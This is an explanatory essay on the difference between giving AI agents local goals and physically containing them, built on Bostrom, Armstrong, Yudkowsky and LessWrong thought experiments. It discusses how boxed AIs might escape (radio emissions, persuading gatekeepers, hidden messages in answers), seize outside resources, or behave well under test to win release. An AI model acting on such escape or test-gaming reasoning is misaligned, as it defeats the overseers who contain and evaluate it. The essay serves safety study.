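# Local goals and physical containment as separate safety properties of AI agents

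## What a local goal is and what containment is

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Its designers can limit the harm it might do by giving it a local goal, which depends only on what happens in a restricted region, simulation, task or period. They can also use containment, a barrier that stops the agent's actions from affecting anything beyond that region. An agent can have either property without the other, although the word "sandboxed" suggests both. An argument that a system is safe may depend on one of them in particular.

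*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) uses the example of an agent instructed to get the highest possible score in a simulated video game. The example helps explain why researchers should test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across the board, inside a secure container. The agent's objective determines whether it cares about anything beyond the game, because the objective defines what counts as a better result. Whether the agent can affect anything beyond the game depends on the machine, its network connections and permissions, and the people who read its screen. Researchers can't tell from the scoring rule whether the computer has an internet connection, or from the connection what the score counts.

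### Goals and their domains

Saying that an agent cares about something is shorthand for a claim about its utility function, which assigns a number to every way events might turn out. For each available action, an ideal agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given that action, then adds up the products. It picks the action with the highest total. Few real systems contain an explicit utility function, so observers usually infer one from the system's design and behaviour.

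A final goal is whatever the utility function itself rewards. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world and spends much of its time thinking about how to make money. For the game-playing agent, the score is the final goal, and finding where the game hides its bonus points is an instrumental goal.

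Call the restricted region that a goal is about its domain, and everything else, including the people who run the agent, the outside. Let *d* stand for all that happens in the domain and *o* for all that happens outside it. In general a utility function can depend on both, so we write it U(*d*, *o*). A goal is local when *o* drops out:

U(*d*, *o*) = *u*(*d*) for every *o*.

Two histories of the world that contain the same game then get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. The definition rules out only direct dependence on the outside. A power cut in the middle of a game is an outside event, and it lowers the score by changing *d*. Under a local goal, outside events have no value of their own, but they can still matter through their effect on *d*.

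A goal can be local in space. For example, a warehouse robot's goal might depend only on the state of the shelves in one building. A goal can also be local in time, if it depends only on the current episode, which is a bounded stretch of activity with its own reward. An agent that maximises only the reward of the current step or episode is called myopic. A goal can also be local to a simulation, as the game-playing agent's is.

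Limits in time can also be soft. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an overview of ways to control an AI that only answers questions, suggests a high discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less and so discourages long plans. If each step halves the value of a reward, a reward ten steps away counts for 1/1024 of an immediate one. This fraction never reaches zero, so a large enough reward in the far future could still outweigh a modest one now, and only a hard cut-off makes the goal strictly local in time.

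The limits of a local goal are hard to define precisely. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls the definition of space and time the biggest challenge for an AI that follows explicit rules. An AI that could redefine its own clock could stretch a deadline, and one that arrived at a new theory of physics might conclude that the objects in its restrictions do not exist. The passage is about rules, but a goal "about this room until midnight" also depends on how space and time are defined. Limits seem easier to define in a simulation, because a programmer has already written down everything its state consists of. The designer still has to decide whether "the score" means the count inside the game or the number that reaches the agent, since a fault between the two could make them differ.

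### What a box closes off

Containment concerns effects that run from the agent to the outside. Isolation is the reverse barrier, which stops the outside from affecting the domain. Using do(·) for something that an experimenter sets and does not merely observe, containment holds when P(*o* | do(*a*)) is the same for every action *a* open to the agent. Isolation holds when P(*d* | do(*a*), do(*o*)) is the same for every state *o* of the outside. (Causal influence diagrams, graphs of decisions, events and utilities, express the same dependencies as arrows.)

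A program can be contained without being isolated, for example if it reads live share prices and trades pretend money, and nobody looks at its trades. A program that works on a fixed set of puzzles and broadcasts its answers by radio, but has no receiver, is isolated but not contained.

The everyday word "box" covers both barriers, and the technical literature does not use separate terms for them consistently. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) distinguishes the last two. Confinement uses measures built into the system to restrict the AI's ability to affect the rest of the world, while containment also includes measures taken outside the system. Under those definitions, neither has to block every effect, as long as it prevents the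 AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly a lead that nobody else could overcome.

Babcock and colleagues use "containment" even more broadly, to mean that the AGI cannot tamper with its environment without authorisation and that researchers' observations of it stay trustworthy. Their requirements limit both the information that leaves the AGI and the information that reaches it. The container should block internet access and signals sent by radio interference, prevent the AGI from reading deleted files left on a disk, and stop experiments that share hardware from passing information to each other. Protecting the log files is a further task that neither barrier, as defined above, includes.

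The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of containment in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Physical containment lets the AI act only through a specific set of devices. Informational containment restricts the flow of information both in and out. At the extreme, people would type questions and the AI could reply only "yes" or "no".

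*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends restricting the AI's output, because a system limited to three possible answers needs much longer to manipulate anyone. It argues that restricting the input would help less, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question and its operators could not tell how much they had revealed. If that is right, a narrow channel can come fairly close to containment while remaining far from isolation.

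Complete containment would also make an agent useless. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that an AI must interact with the world to be of any use. When a researcher reads the game-playing agent's score and publishes it, the agent has already affected the world outside the barrier. The computer's waste heat also crosses the barrier. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* would permit that heat but forbid a laser aimed at the outside. In practice, containment means a barrier with a list of exceptions, which should include the people who read the agent's output. The same overview reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in five role-playing experiments and talked the human gatekeeper into releasing him in three. Five conversations between people are weak evidence about machines, but they show why text on a screen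 counts as an action with effects.

### The four combinations

The goal and the barrier can vary separately, so there are four kinds of case. The examples below use the game-playing agent and an agent whose goal concerns the whole planet.

| | Contained | Not contained |
|---|---|---|
| Local goal | The game-playing agent on a sealed computer with no network | The same agent on a server with internet access |
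| Goal not local | An agent that values the world's total forest cover, on a sealed computer with no network | The forest agent with internet access and a budget for buying land |

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom's book is the standard source for this division. He asks how developers could keep control of an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and sorts the answers into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Capability control includes boxing, incentives, stunting (with slow hardware or little data, for example) and tripwires that shut the system down when it shows a warning sign. Motivation selection includes writing down the right values directly, specifying a procedure for the AI to find them, making a mind that already has good motives more intelligent, and domesticity, which means limiting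 the AI's ambitions. The division is somewhat older than the book. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which builds on a 2011 paper that Bostrom co-wrote, already separates capability control from motivational control.

The idea of a local goal developed from Bostrom's idea of domesticity. In a passage Danaher quotes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Bostrom suggests that developers could give an AI a wish to keep its own actions "on a small scale, within a narrow context". He reasons that nobody can say how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general, with all its trade-offs, but someone might be able to say how it should behave in one situation. Domesticity is broader than goal locality because it also includes goals that forbid outside effects, and such goals attach negative value to those effects.

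The usual example of domesticity is an oracle, an AI whose final goal is to answer questions correctly. Danaher observes that an oracle would normally work inside a box, and that this would make it domesticated "in a sense". This starts to treat two separate properties as one. The box limits what the oracle can do, but any contentment with being in the box would have to come from the oracle's goal. Danaher also points out that correct answers might require vast resources, so acquiring resources could become an instrumental goal. Bostrom says developers could combine the methods by trapping an AI that also has no wish to escape.

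Domesticity works only if the AI understands a small and constrained area of impact the way we do, and Danaher worries that it may not. A physical box doesn't depend on this shared understanding, but its builder must think of every way out. Danaher gives an example that a builder could easily miss. An AI might generate radio waves by moving electrons around in its own processor, so the box might need a metal cage to block them.

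Some measures limit an AI's capability but can be mistaken for limits on its goal. Bostrom's discussion of stunting includes an AI that receives only facts about peptide chemistry. Its goal could still concern the whole world. The data may also be less narrow than it looks, because a very intelligent system might work out a good deal about other subjects from it.

### Restricted domain and bounded range

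The phrase "bounded utility function" also causes confusion. Some writers use it for a function that takes only part of the world into account, which is a local goal. More commonly, it means a function whose values can never exceed some maximum. A function can have either property without the other. A game score with no upper limit depends only on the game. A function that equals 1 if forests cover more of the Earth in 2100 than they do now, and 0 otherwise, has a maximum but depends on the state of the whole planet.

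Bostrom uses the phrase to mean a maximum, in a proposal that Danaher quotes in his summary for IEET. The AI values secret reward tokens. The first gives it 99% of its maximum possible utility, the second 99% of what remains, and so on, so that *n* tokens are worth 1 − 0.01ⁿ of the maximum. Suppose disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, cooperation carries a risk below 1%, and losing a token ends the supply. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the remaining utility, while disobedience is worth at most 0.98, even if it secures every later token.

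The AI narrowly prefers to cooperate because distant tokens are worth almost nothing to it. But the arrangement does not make it indifferent to the people who hold the tokens. Bostrom himself worries that the AI might come to distrust them, or fear that they will become incapacitated, and take precautions that endanger everyone else. Capping the AI's utility limits how much it can gain, but any part of the world could still affect whether it gets that utility.

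### The Cartesian boundary

All of these definitions assume an identifiable boundary between the agent and its environment. The usual version of this assumption is called Cartesian, after Descartes, who separated mind from body. In a Cartesian set-up, the only things that cross the boundary are sensory information going to the agent and motor outputs going to the environment. Yudkowsky's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two examples that violate this assumption, a person eating a psychedelic mushroom that changes how they think and an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. His *Cartesian agent* describes the formal version, in which the agent and the environment are separate idealised computers that exchange signals.

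The best-known theoretical agent of this type is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Its calculation treats the environment only as something that turns actions into observations and rewards, so it doesn't represent events that change how AIXI computes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such an agent as having a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that stays fixed whatever happens in the environment.

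Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the assumption with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. Because he is not part of the game, he never has to think about his own brain. Their other character, Emmy, is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, is made of the same materials, and can change herself or be harmed. Real AI systems are in Emmy's position. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that they depend on their environment for resources and are vulnerable to spying, manipulation and damage. Orseau and Ring's *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) formalizes this in two steps. It first has the agent share its storage with the environment, then has the environment perform all of the agent's computations.

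Agents built on large language models, programs that first learn to predict text, have a further dividing line. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) places it between the learned model, which produces text, and an engineered runtime, which turns that text into actions and holds the permissions, stopping rules and sandboxing. The runtime's settings reach the model only if the runtime writes them into the model's input. An engineer can therefore loosen the sandbox without retraining the model, or narrow the model's task without changing its permissions. Both the model and the runtime are software that needs a physical machine to run.

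That machine lies outside most domains. For the game-playing agent, Alexei's clean separation holds at most within the rules of the game. The agent's score also depends on the processor that computes its next move, the electricity supply and the technician who can end the run, all of which are outside the game.

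## Thought experiments: each property without the other

An agent can need things that its goal assigns no value to, as the game-playing agent needs electricity. How much this matters depends on what the agent could gain from outside and what stops it from trying. Much of the early discussion consists of thought experiments in which someone imagines an AI far more capable than any person, gives it a goal or puts it in a box, and works out what it would do.

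### The small area and the factory

*The Friendly AI Game*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, opens with a suggestion from a London meet-up that developers might make a powerful AI safe by having it care only about a small geographical area. The user Cipergoth replied that this AI would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

The post turned the exchange into a game in which some players propose a utility function for a "Friendly AI" (one whose goals are good for humanity) and others explain why a superhuman intelligence with that function would do something hideous. The person who proposed the small-area idea replied in the thread that they hoped they hadn't presented it as a definite solution.

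Suppose the area is a walled garden near several towns, and the AI's utility depends only on how beautiful the garden is. The AI would soon run short of soil, energy and computing power if it used only what is inside the wall, so it can do much more for the garden by bringing in metal, energy and computers from the surrounding country. Dismantling the towns in the process doesn't lower its utility, because only the garden counts.

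The AI therefore has an instrumental incentive to control the towns. An agent that needs the towns' materials has a reason to take them apart, and not caring about the towns removes one reason to hold back. It's easy to mistake this indifference for a tendency to leave the towns alone, perhaps because people seldom bother to take apart things they don't care about.

The factory reply depends on how much the AI could gain by taking outside resources and how likely it is to succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the garden scores 100 points if the AI works with what it has, and 1,000 if it takes resources from outside. If it tries and fails, its neighbours switch it off and the garden scores 0. If the probability of success is *p*, the attempt has an expected score of 1,000*p*, so the AI prefers it whenever *p* is above 0.1. If outside resources could only raise the score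 to 101, *p* would have to be above 100/101, or about 0.99. On a computer with no way to affect the towns, *p* is 0 and the AI works with what it has. An AI whose goal subtracted 5,000 points for destroyed towns would not make the attempt at any value of *p*, but its goal would no longer be local.

So the factory scenario follows only if outside resources would substantially improve the domain, the AI has a fair chance of getting them, and a failed attempt wouldn't set it back too much. A local goal neither guarantees nor rules out any of these conditions.

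The AI could also harm the towns when they are of no use to the garden, for example by pouring its waste over the wall. This is by-product harm, which is damage outside the domain that the agent neither seeks nor uses and that has no bearing on its goal. An AI with a local goal therefore has no reason to use resources to prevent it.

The same problem arises for goals that are local in time. A player of *The Friendly AI Game* proposed an AI that makes one cheesecake within about a day, good enough to satisfy a human judge. The AI tries to keep its costs low and obey property law, and nothing that happens after a year counts. A critic imagined it engineering a virus that makes the judge easier to please and kills everyone after the year is up. The proposer answered that this would be slower and more expensive than baking a decent cheesecake, and that the AI's goal penalises delay and expense.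 That seems a good answer to this story, but it works because the harmless plan happens to be faster and cheaper, and the one-year limit gives the AI no reason to protect anything that comes after it.

Even a modest goal can allow large plans. Another proposal in the thread was an AI that deposits 100 dollars in a bank account and then shuts down. A critic pointed out that if a simple method worked with 99.9% probability, the AI might raise this to 99.999% with a drastic precaution, such as starting a nuclear war to distract anyone who might interfere. The proposer found this hard to believe, because simpler methods would be more reliable and distracting people would hardly help. They disagree about which plans would raise the probability, but neither claims that the AI would reject a real improvement because of the harm it caused elsewhere.

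### The question-answering AI

The first proposal in the game was an oracle whose only goal is to give correct answers to yes-or-no questions in a formal language. Its domain is about as small as possible, since each answer is a single word. A player replied with a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the AI is asked whether the answer to the ultimate question of life is 42. The AI says that the question is tricky and that it will have to turn the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

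Danaher's point that an oracle might want resources applies here, and the joke illustrates that an AI with a small domain can still want a lot of them. How much it wants depends on how hard the question is. A yes-or-no question in mathematics can require more computation than any existing machine could finish, and an AI that wants the right answer can always use more hardware to look for it or check it.

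A second player suggested that the AI would change people so that they asked easy questions as fast as possible. The AI would have a reason to increase the number of questions if its goal were to give as many correct answers as possible, but not if its goal were only to answer the current question. With the second goal, it might still want the solar system.

Yudkowsky (2008) makes a similar argument in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argues that an oracle, though people imagine it as passively knowing things, would need a powerful optimisation process to acquire knowledge, process information efficiently and improve its own source code. Each of those activities involves choosing between actions, so an AI can do harm while it is working out what to say. *Dreams of Friendliness* also argues that a superintelligence will search for causal pathways to its goal other than the ones its designers had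 in mind. An oracle's designers expect it to take a question, think and then answer, but the goal of answering correctly does not confine the AI to the computer they gave it for thinking.

### Armstrong's abstract room

In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to give an AI a goal so local that the AI would have no use for a factory. The proposal starts with an extremely detailed model of a sealed room that does not physically exist. The room contains a person, enough food, drink and air for a month, and medical equipment such as programmable surgical tools, devices for mixing chemicals and a loudspeaker. The model also specifies how the AI's commands enter the room and how results come out.

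Armstrong gives the AI preferences only over what happens in this abstract room. He regards this as the ultimate box because a physical box has to be cut off from the rest of the universe, while his model contains nothing outside the room. Armstrong describes his AI as the inverse of AIXI, a theoretical agent that operates on the real world as if it existed in an abstract one. His AI exists in the real world but operates on an abstract one.

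The procedure goes as follows:

1. The programmers give the modelled person an advanced cancer, and define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can.
2. The AI looks for a series of commands to the room that leaves the person in that state, and outputs the results.
3. Armstrong expects the first solutions to kill the person through some hole in the definition. The programmers tighten it, perhaps add more tools, and run the AI again.
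4. After a few rounds, the AI may find something that people would recognise as a cure. The programmers study how it works and try to adapt it to real patients.

They can also vary the type of cancer, and require a solution that works for all of them.

The AI must have no preferences about the real world, including about later versions of itself that work on the same or similar problems. If it wanted later runs to succeed, it would have a reason to influence the programmers, who write the problem for the next run after reading the results of this one. Armstrong suggests several ways to avoid this, including resets between runs, high discount rates and a rigorous definition of the problem. A reset erases what the AI remembers, which makes it hard to carry a plan from one run to the next, while the definition of the goal determines whether the AI values the next run at all.

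If all this works, the AI has no motive to hide tricks in its output to trap or seduce its readers, because they aren't in the room. Armstrong would still like the modelled patient to be obedient and rather dim, so that the AI has no need to manipulate the patient and doesn't develop techniques that might accidentally affect an onlooker. He also sees a risk that the AI will create another general intelligence inside the room, though he expects it to want effects only within the room.

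The proposal assumes a nearly perfect model of a human being, which would require at least whole-brain emulation (simulating an entire brain on a computer). Armstrong says the case of a worse model is unsolved. For problems closer to pure mathematics, programmers may be able to specify everything today.

Several commenters objected that a good enough simulation of a cancer patient might be conscious, in which case the programmers would have built a torture chamber. Armstrong admitted he had not considered this and said he could find safer examples. The objection applies to every sandbox that contains a mind, because neither a local goal nor a barrier around the domain protects whoever is inside.

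### A running simulation and a fixed model

Another commenter on *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* thought that the AI would care about the real world because people there keep giving its virtual patients cancer. The only way to cure the patients for good might be to take over that "meddlesome" world and stop them. Someone replied that this is why the AI's motivation should refer only to the model, with a reset after each episode. The commenter objected that the AI's motivation includes reality for as long as reality causally influences the model.

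The commenter's example was an AI that plays a first-person shooter against human opponents. Its goal is to win, which happens inside the game. But if the AI discovered who its opponents were, it might distract them with embarrassing facts about their private lives. Those facts are outside the game, but using them could help the AI win.

A defender of the proposal replied that it depends on how the programmers set up the AI. In the defender's account, the programmers give the AI a finished model instead of plugging it into Armstrong's room as if the room were a game. The AI then searches for a series of actions that achieves the goal according to that model. The defender compared this task to factoring a large number, finding the shortest path through a maze or proving a theorem, and called the room just a very big formal maths problem.

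In a running game, the outcome in the domain, *d* = *g*(*a*, *o*), depends on the agent's action *a* and the state of the outside *o*. The agent's utility is *u*(*g*(*a*, *o*)), so if it can change *o* in a way that improves *d*, it has an incentive to do so, even though *o* is not itself an input to *u*. With a fixed model *M*, the AI gives a plan *m* the score *u*(*M*(*m*)). The model is a mathematical function that does not take the state of the outside as an input, so nothing the AI does to a real person can change *M*(*m*).

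The commenter is therefore right about an agent that acts on a running simulation, as long as something outside can alter the simulation and the agent can affect that thing. The defender is right about a planner that only scores plans against a fixed model. Both descriptions can fit the phrase "an AI that only cares about a virtual world". (The defender added that the AI wouldn't believe in the real world, but that is a claim about its beliefs, and an AI can have a fixed objective without any false beliefs.)

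Armstrong's text describes a fixed model, but the programmers change the definition of a cure after each run, so the real world affects the model from one run to the next. The defender's reply covers a single run. It extends to the whole series only if the AI gives no value to later runs.

The search also has to run on a real computer. If the AI chooses only between series of commands to the room, buying more hardware isn't one of its options. A more flexible AI might also choose how to carry out the search. If its goal is to actually deliver a good plan, it could use the solar system to do so, like the question-answering AI. Armstrong says outputting the results is a secondary part of the goal. If this means the results must appear on a real screen, part of the goal is already about something outside the room.

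Some commenters thought that a fixed model would make the AI safe but not very useful. One wanted to be surprised by an AI's ideas, and expected this one to be only an amazingly good user of the tools it was given. The defender replied that an AI in a well-defined environment could still invent a new drug, or use the tools in the room to build other tools. Another commenter suggested pausing the simulation whenever it strayed too far from established science, doing the experiment in the real world, and entering the result before continuing.

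This approach lets real experiments change the model halfway through a run. That seems like a reasonable way to do science, but an AI that anticipated the changes could value one experimental result over another. The programmers could avoid this by having the AI treat each version of the model as complete and final, but then it would never plan what to learn.

Another objection concerns AIs that learn. Such an AI forms its own models of the fixed model, and its designers would need to prove that none of these represents anything beyond the room. The commenter who raised the objection thought this would be at least as hard as ordinary boxing. They accepted that a simple search through the room's possible states would be fine, but said that a program doing this wouldn't be a self-improving AI. The fixed-model reply is therefore most convincing for programs much more limited than the superintelligence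 Armstrong hoped to use.

### A boxed agent that values the outside

The opposite case is an agent in a secure box whose goal is about the whole world. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the published form of the 2011 paper mentioned earlier, discusses agents that answer questions from inside a box. They define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they conclude that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Their definition restricts how the AI acts but leaves open what it wants. Developers could put an AI with any goal in the same box and ask it the same questions, though they might hope that it wants only to answer correctly.

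An agent that values the world's forest cover has a stake in the outside, meaning that its utility depends on things outside its computer, whether or not it can affect them. If a fire burns down a forest, the outcome is worse by the agent's standards even if the agent never learns of the fire. This is still true if the computer is sealed.

Suppose forests would be worth 40 points to the agent if it stayed in the box and 60 if it got out. An action that gets it out with probability *q*, and leaves the value at 40 if it fails, has an expected value of 40 + 20*q*. The builder of the box can make *q* smaller. If *q* is exactly 0 for every action, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. But getting out would still gain it 20 points, so if a technician later connects the computer to a network, the agent may behave very differently although nobody has changed its goal.

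A boxed agent with a local goal can also have a reason to get out. The game-playing agent, for example, might want a faster processor to improve its game. If engineers could isolate the game so completely that nothing outside affected it, this reason would disappear. The forest agent would still have a reason to get out, because it values the forests themselves, whether or not they affect its computer.

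*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong's shorter companion to the 2012 paper, says that nobody could consider a superintelligent AI safe merely because it is boxed. The claim concerns an AI that wants to escape and is much better at finding ways out than its builders are at blocking them.

### The answer has to leave the box

A completely contained agent would be useless, so the forest agent's developers have to let its answers out. If they ask it for a cheaper way to make paper and then use that method, the agent has affected the world's forests through the one channel they deliberately left open.

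Any correct answer has some effect, and the agent may be able to choose among several. If the developers ask for the cheapest way to make paper, two methods might cost the same while one uses far less wood. The forest agent would recommend that one, so an unstated preference about something other than price would decide the answer. The developers might welcome this bias, but they would face the same situation with an agent whose goal they disliked.

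Restricting the form of an agent's answers gives it fewer answers to choose from. An answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers letting the AI give the first three significant figures of a probability, which allows 900 possible answers, or nearly ten bits. This increases the risk of a hidden message, according to the paper, but people would need to ask fewer follow-up questions. A page of instructions for making a drug carries thousands of bits. More useful kinds of answer tend to give the agent more choice.

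According to the same paper, even very short answers can steer human development through their content, and an oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to turn it off. In that case the box would still be intact, and the agent's influence would come from people's reliance on what it tells them.

The agent's goal matters most at this opening, because the barrier doesn't apply there. The AI in Armstrong's abstract room has no reason to prefer an answer for its effect on the reader if its goal really is confined to the room. The companion paper similarly suggests adjusting an oracle's utility function so that the AI is indifferent to how its answers affect humans. Developers who can do this have limited what the agent cares about as well as what it can affect.

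Some harm could still occur. A cure that works on the modelled patient might be dangerous to other people, and an AI that is indifferent to those people wouldn't add a warning unless the question called for one. Players of *The Friendly AI Game* suggested other examples. A villain could ask a truthful oracle how to destroy the world and follow the instructions. An AI that only proved theorems might impress other people so much that they built their own without the safety measures. In both cases, the harm can happen even if the agent has no interest in the outside world and its box works as intended.

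One player suggested restricting an AI's influence to a geographical area, which is containment by rule. Another replied that moving a single air molecule has effects everywhere, and asked how to tell the effects that matter from the ones that don't. Engineers can ignore the molecule's effects for most purposes, but not the effects of the AI's answers, which are supposed to matter.

### Good conduct inside the box

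In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, Armstrong warns against letting an AI out of the box once it has behaved well for long enough in a virtual world, because the real world is very different from a stripped-down, controlled one. Making the virtual world more realistic doesn't simply solve the problem, since it also makes the AI more likely to come up with something that is dangerous outside.

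A proposal in *The Friendly AI Game* shows two separate reasons for the warning. Developers would build about 500 AIs and keep them in a simulated universe, where the AIs wouldn't know about ours. They would delete the worst-behaved, recombine the rest with some mutation, and repeat until they had an AI that consistently behaved well. They would then copy it into the real world. A critic replied that the simulation couldn't offer as many resources as the real world, so the developers would never see how the AI behaved after using those extra resources to improve itself. The proposer thought that enough computing power would allow a reasonable simulation of physics. The critic conceded that some kinds of self-improvement were possible inside the simulation, but maintained that the AI might not change for the worse until it got more hardware.

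The AI can fail this way without deceiving anyone, because it behaves well under the test conditions and those conditions then change. The companion paper on oracles raises the same worry about AIs that learn from human feedback, because a concept learned in training may mean something different to the AI in a new role.

An agent with a goal about the outside world could also behave well because it expects good conduct to earn its release. The forest agent, for example, could plant forests once released. A trustworthy agent would behave well too, so good conduct does little to tell the two apart.

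Bayes' theorem makes this more exact. In an invented example, developers think an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe agent passes every test, and test results are independent. If an unsafe agent fails half of the tests, five passes in a row reduce the probability that the agent is unsafe from 50% to about 3%. If an unsafe agent recognises most of the tests and fails only one in twenty, the same five passes reduce the probability to about 44%. The developers see the same record in both cases, so to interpret it they would need to know how often an unsafe agent fails a test, which is hard to learn from agents that pass.

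*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a way to make tests harder to recognise. People would ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time, and would pick answers at random to check after the AI had responded, so it couldn't save its honest answers for the test. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers were all correct, testers could be 95% confident that the rate of wrong answers was below about 0.3%. This would be good evidence about answers to questions of that kind, but weak evidence about answers that nobody can check or about what the AI would do with a network connection. The paper describes leaving something tempting where the AI is forbidden to go as a less reliable test, because it may catch an early system but is unlikely to fool one more intelligent than its testers.

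### The case for containment

Despite these problems, containing a superintelligence has an advantage that no local goal can offer. The people who build the barrier don't need to know what the agent wants, because the definition of containment doesn't include a utility function. A sealed computer with no network keeps the forest agent away from the land market, and would do the same for an agent that wants to get rid of trees.

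Physical containment is valuable because developers often can't read an agent's goal from its code or be sure what it learned in training. If they try to give an agent a local goal and make a mistake, nothing in the goal will limit the damage, but a barrier around the agent will still work as well as it did before.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also argues that libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would disagree about which autonomous AI was safe, because each would want it to have their own values. They could all agree, however, that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. The paper remarks that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to a safe oracle. It supports the argument with Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A description of any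 group's values would be very long, while "stay in the box and answer accurately" is shorter, so the oracle should be much easier to specify. The paper cautions against taking this measure too literally.

The argument is stronger for the box than for the oracle as a whole. An oracle's accuracy depends on how the AI works and what it aims at, so the groups would still have to get part of its motivation right. Yudkowsky's objection that an oracle needs the same powerful optimisation as any other AI also applies to that part. People who agree on what a safe oracle is may also disagree strongly about what to ask it. Still, rival groups could specify and inspect a physical barrier together without settling any of their disagreements about values.

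The companion paper also defends imperfect precautions. Denying an oracle any means of manufacturing things removes a large class of dangers, even if others remain. The paper argues that "dumb" precautions are better than clever ones, because an AI might defeat an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it can't kick down a wall. It concludes that developers should always use physical controls, although these are not enough to make an oracle safe.

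Builders of a barrier still have to judge how capable the agent is, since a box that holds a chess program may not hold a superintelligence. Containment requires them to assess the agent's abilities instead of its goals. For today's narrower systems this is often an advantage, because a program's abilities are easier to measure than its goals. The advantage shrinks as the agent's abilities approach or exceed those of the people measuring them.

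### From possible cases to likely ones

An inference is valid only if its conclusion is true in every possible case where its premises are true, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, however strange. The garden AI shows that an agent with a local goal won't necessarily leave the outside alone, and the forest agent shows that a contained agent can still have a reason to affect the outside. Both counterexamples hold even though nobody has built these agents.

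The likelihood of the bad case depends on facts that the stories invent. The garden AI attacks the towns if its chance of success is above 0.1, a threshold that comes from made-up scores. The original reply assumes an AI that can convert the universe into a factory. A weaker agent might decide, like the proposer's cheesecake maker, that this would take too many resources. To estimate the danger from a real system, researchers would have to find out what it could gain from outside its domain, what it can do, and what resources an attempt would take.

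Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine what a formal model would need to test arguments like these. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. They compare the problem to predicting whether a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will hit it. A model with a stationary Moon can't test the argument that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, however accurate the model is in other ways.

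They conclude that, for the extinction argument, the model must let the agent modify or dismantle virtually any part of the environment and must include outcomes that represent extinction. Concepts such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic elements of the model, because part of the argument is that these are hard to define. The model must also include at least one of several features that could let an agent get around restrictions, such as other agents that respond flexibly to what it does. Many existing test environments don't meet these conditions. The factory reply has similar requirements. If the agent can't use the scenery around a simulated garden, researchers can't learn from its staying in the garden whether it would leave the towns alone.

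Kovarik and colleagues also point out that simple thought experiments tend to rest on an unstated assumption that the definition of the AI's utility function exists somewhere outside the universe. The garden AI dismantles everything around it, and its goal stays exactly as the designers wrote it. In a real machine, the goal is stored in hardware that the agent might alter or damage, perhaps by accident. The agent might then pursue something other than the garden or stop working altogether, and the thought experiment doesn't determine which.

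Each of these conditions makes a model more complicated. The three researchers suspect that a model meeting all of them may be too complex for rigorous proof, while experiments might require building the systems people are worried about. They also point out that the hypothesis assumes arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may never be achievable. They add that researchers might be able to split the question into smaller problems and study each with a manageable model.

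## Ignoring the outside, avoiding it, and not believing in it

The garden AI dismantles the towns because its goal gives them no weight and because it knows they contain useful metal. A designer could try to save the towns without building a wall by making the AI's goal count damage to them as a loss, or by making the AI unaware that they exist. People have described all of these designs as an AI that stays in its box because it wants to, but they work and fail in different ways.

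An AI that ignores the outside has a local goal, U(*d*, *o*) = *u*(*d*). An AI that avoids the outside has a goal such as U(*d*, *o*) = *u*(*d*) − *μR*(*o*), where *R* measures how far the outside has moved from what it would otherwise have been and *μ* sets how much that matters. This goal isn't local, because it depends on *o*. An AI that doesn't believe in the outside assigns zero probability to its existence, whatever the AI's utility function is.

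### An AI with orders to stay in

The LessWrong post *AI that doesn’t want to get out* describes an imaginary building full of energy supplies, raw material for computers, and disks holding every fact people have learned in five thousand years. The AI inside has one week to invent a cure for AIDS that destroys HIV and affects nothing else. It may do almost anything within 10,000 cubic metres, roughly a cube 21.5 metres on a side, but it may not fetch matter, energy or knowledge from outside, or let anything out except evenly spread waste heat. It writes its answer in a printed book with no computer code, then shuts down. Overall, the AI should leave the world as it would have been if the AI had spent the week in another universe.

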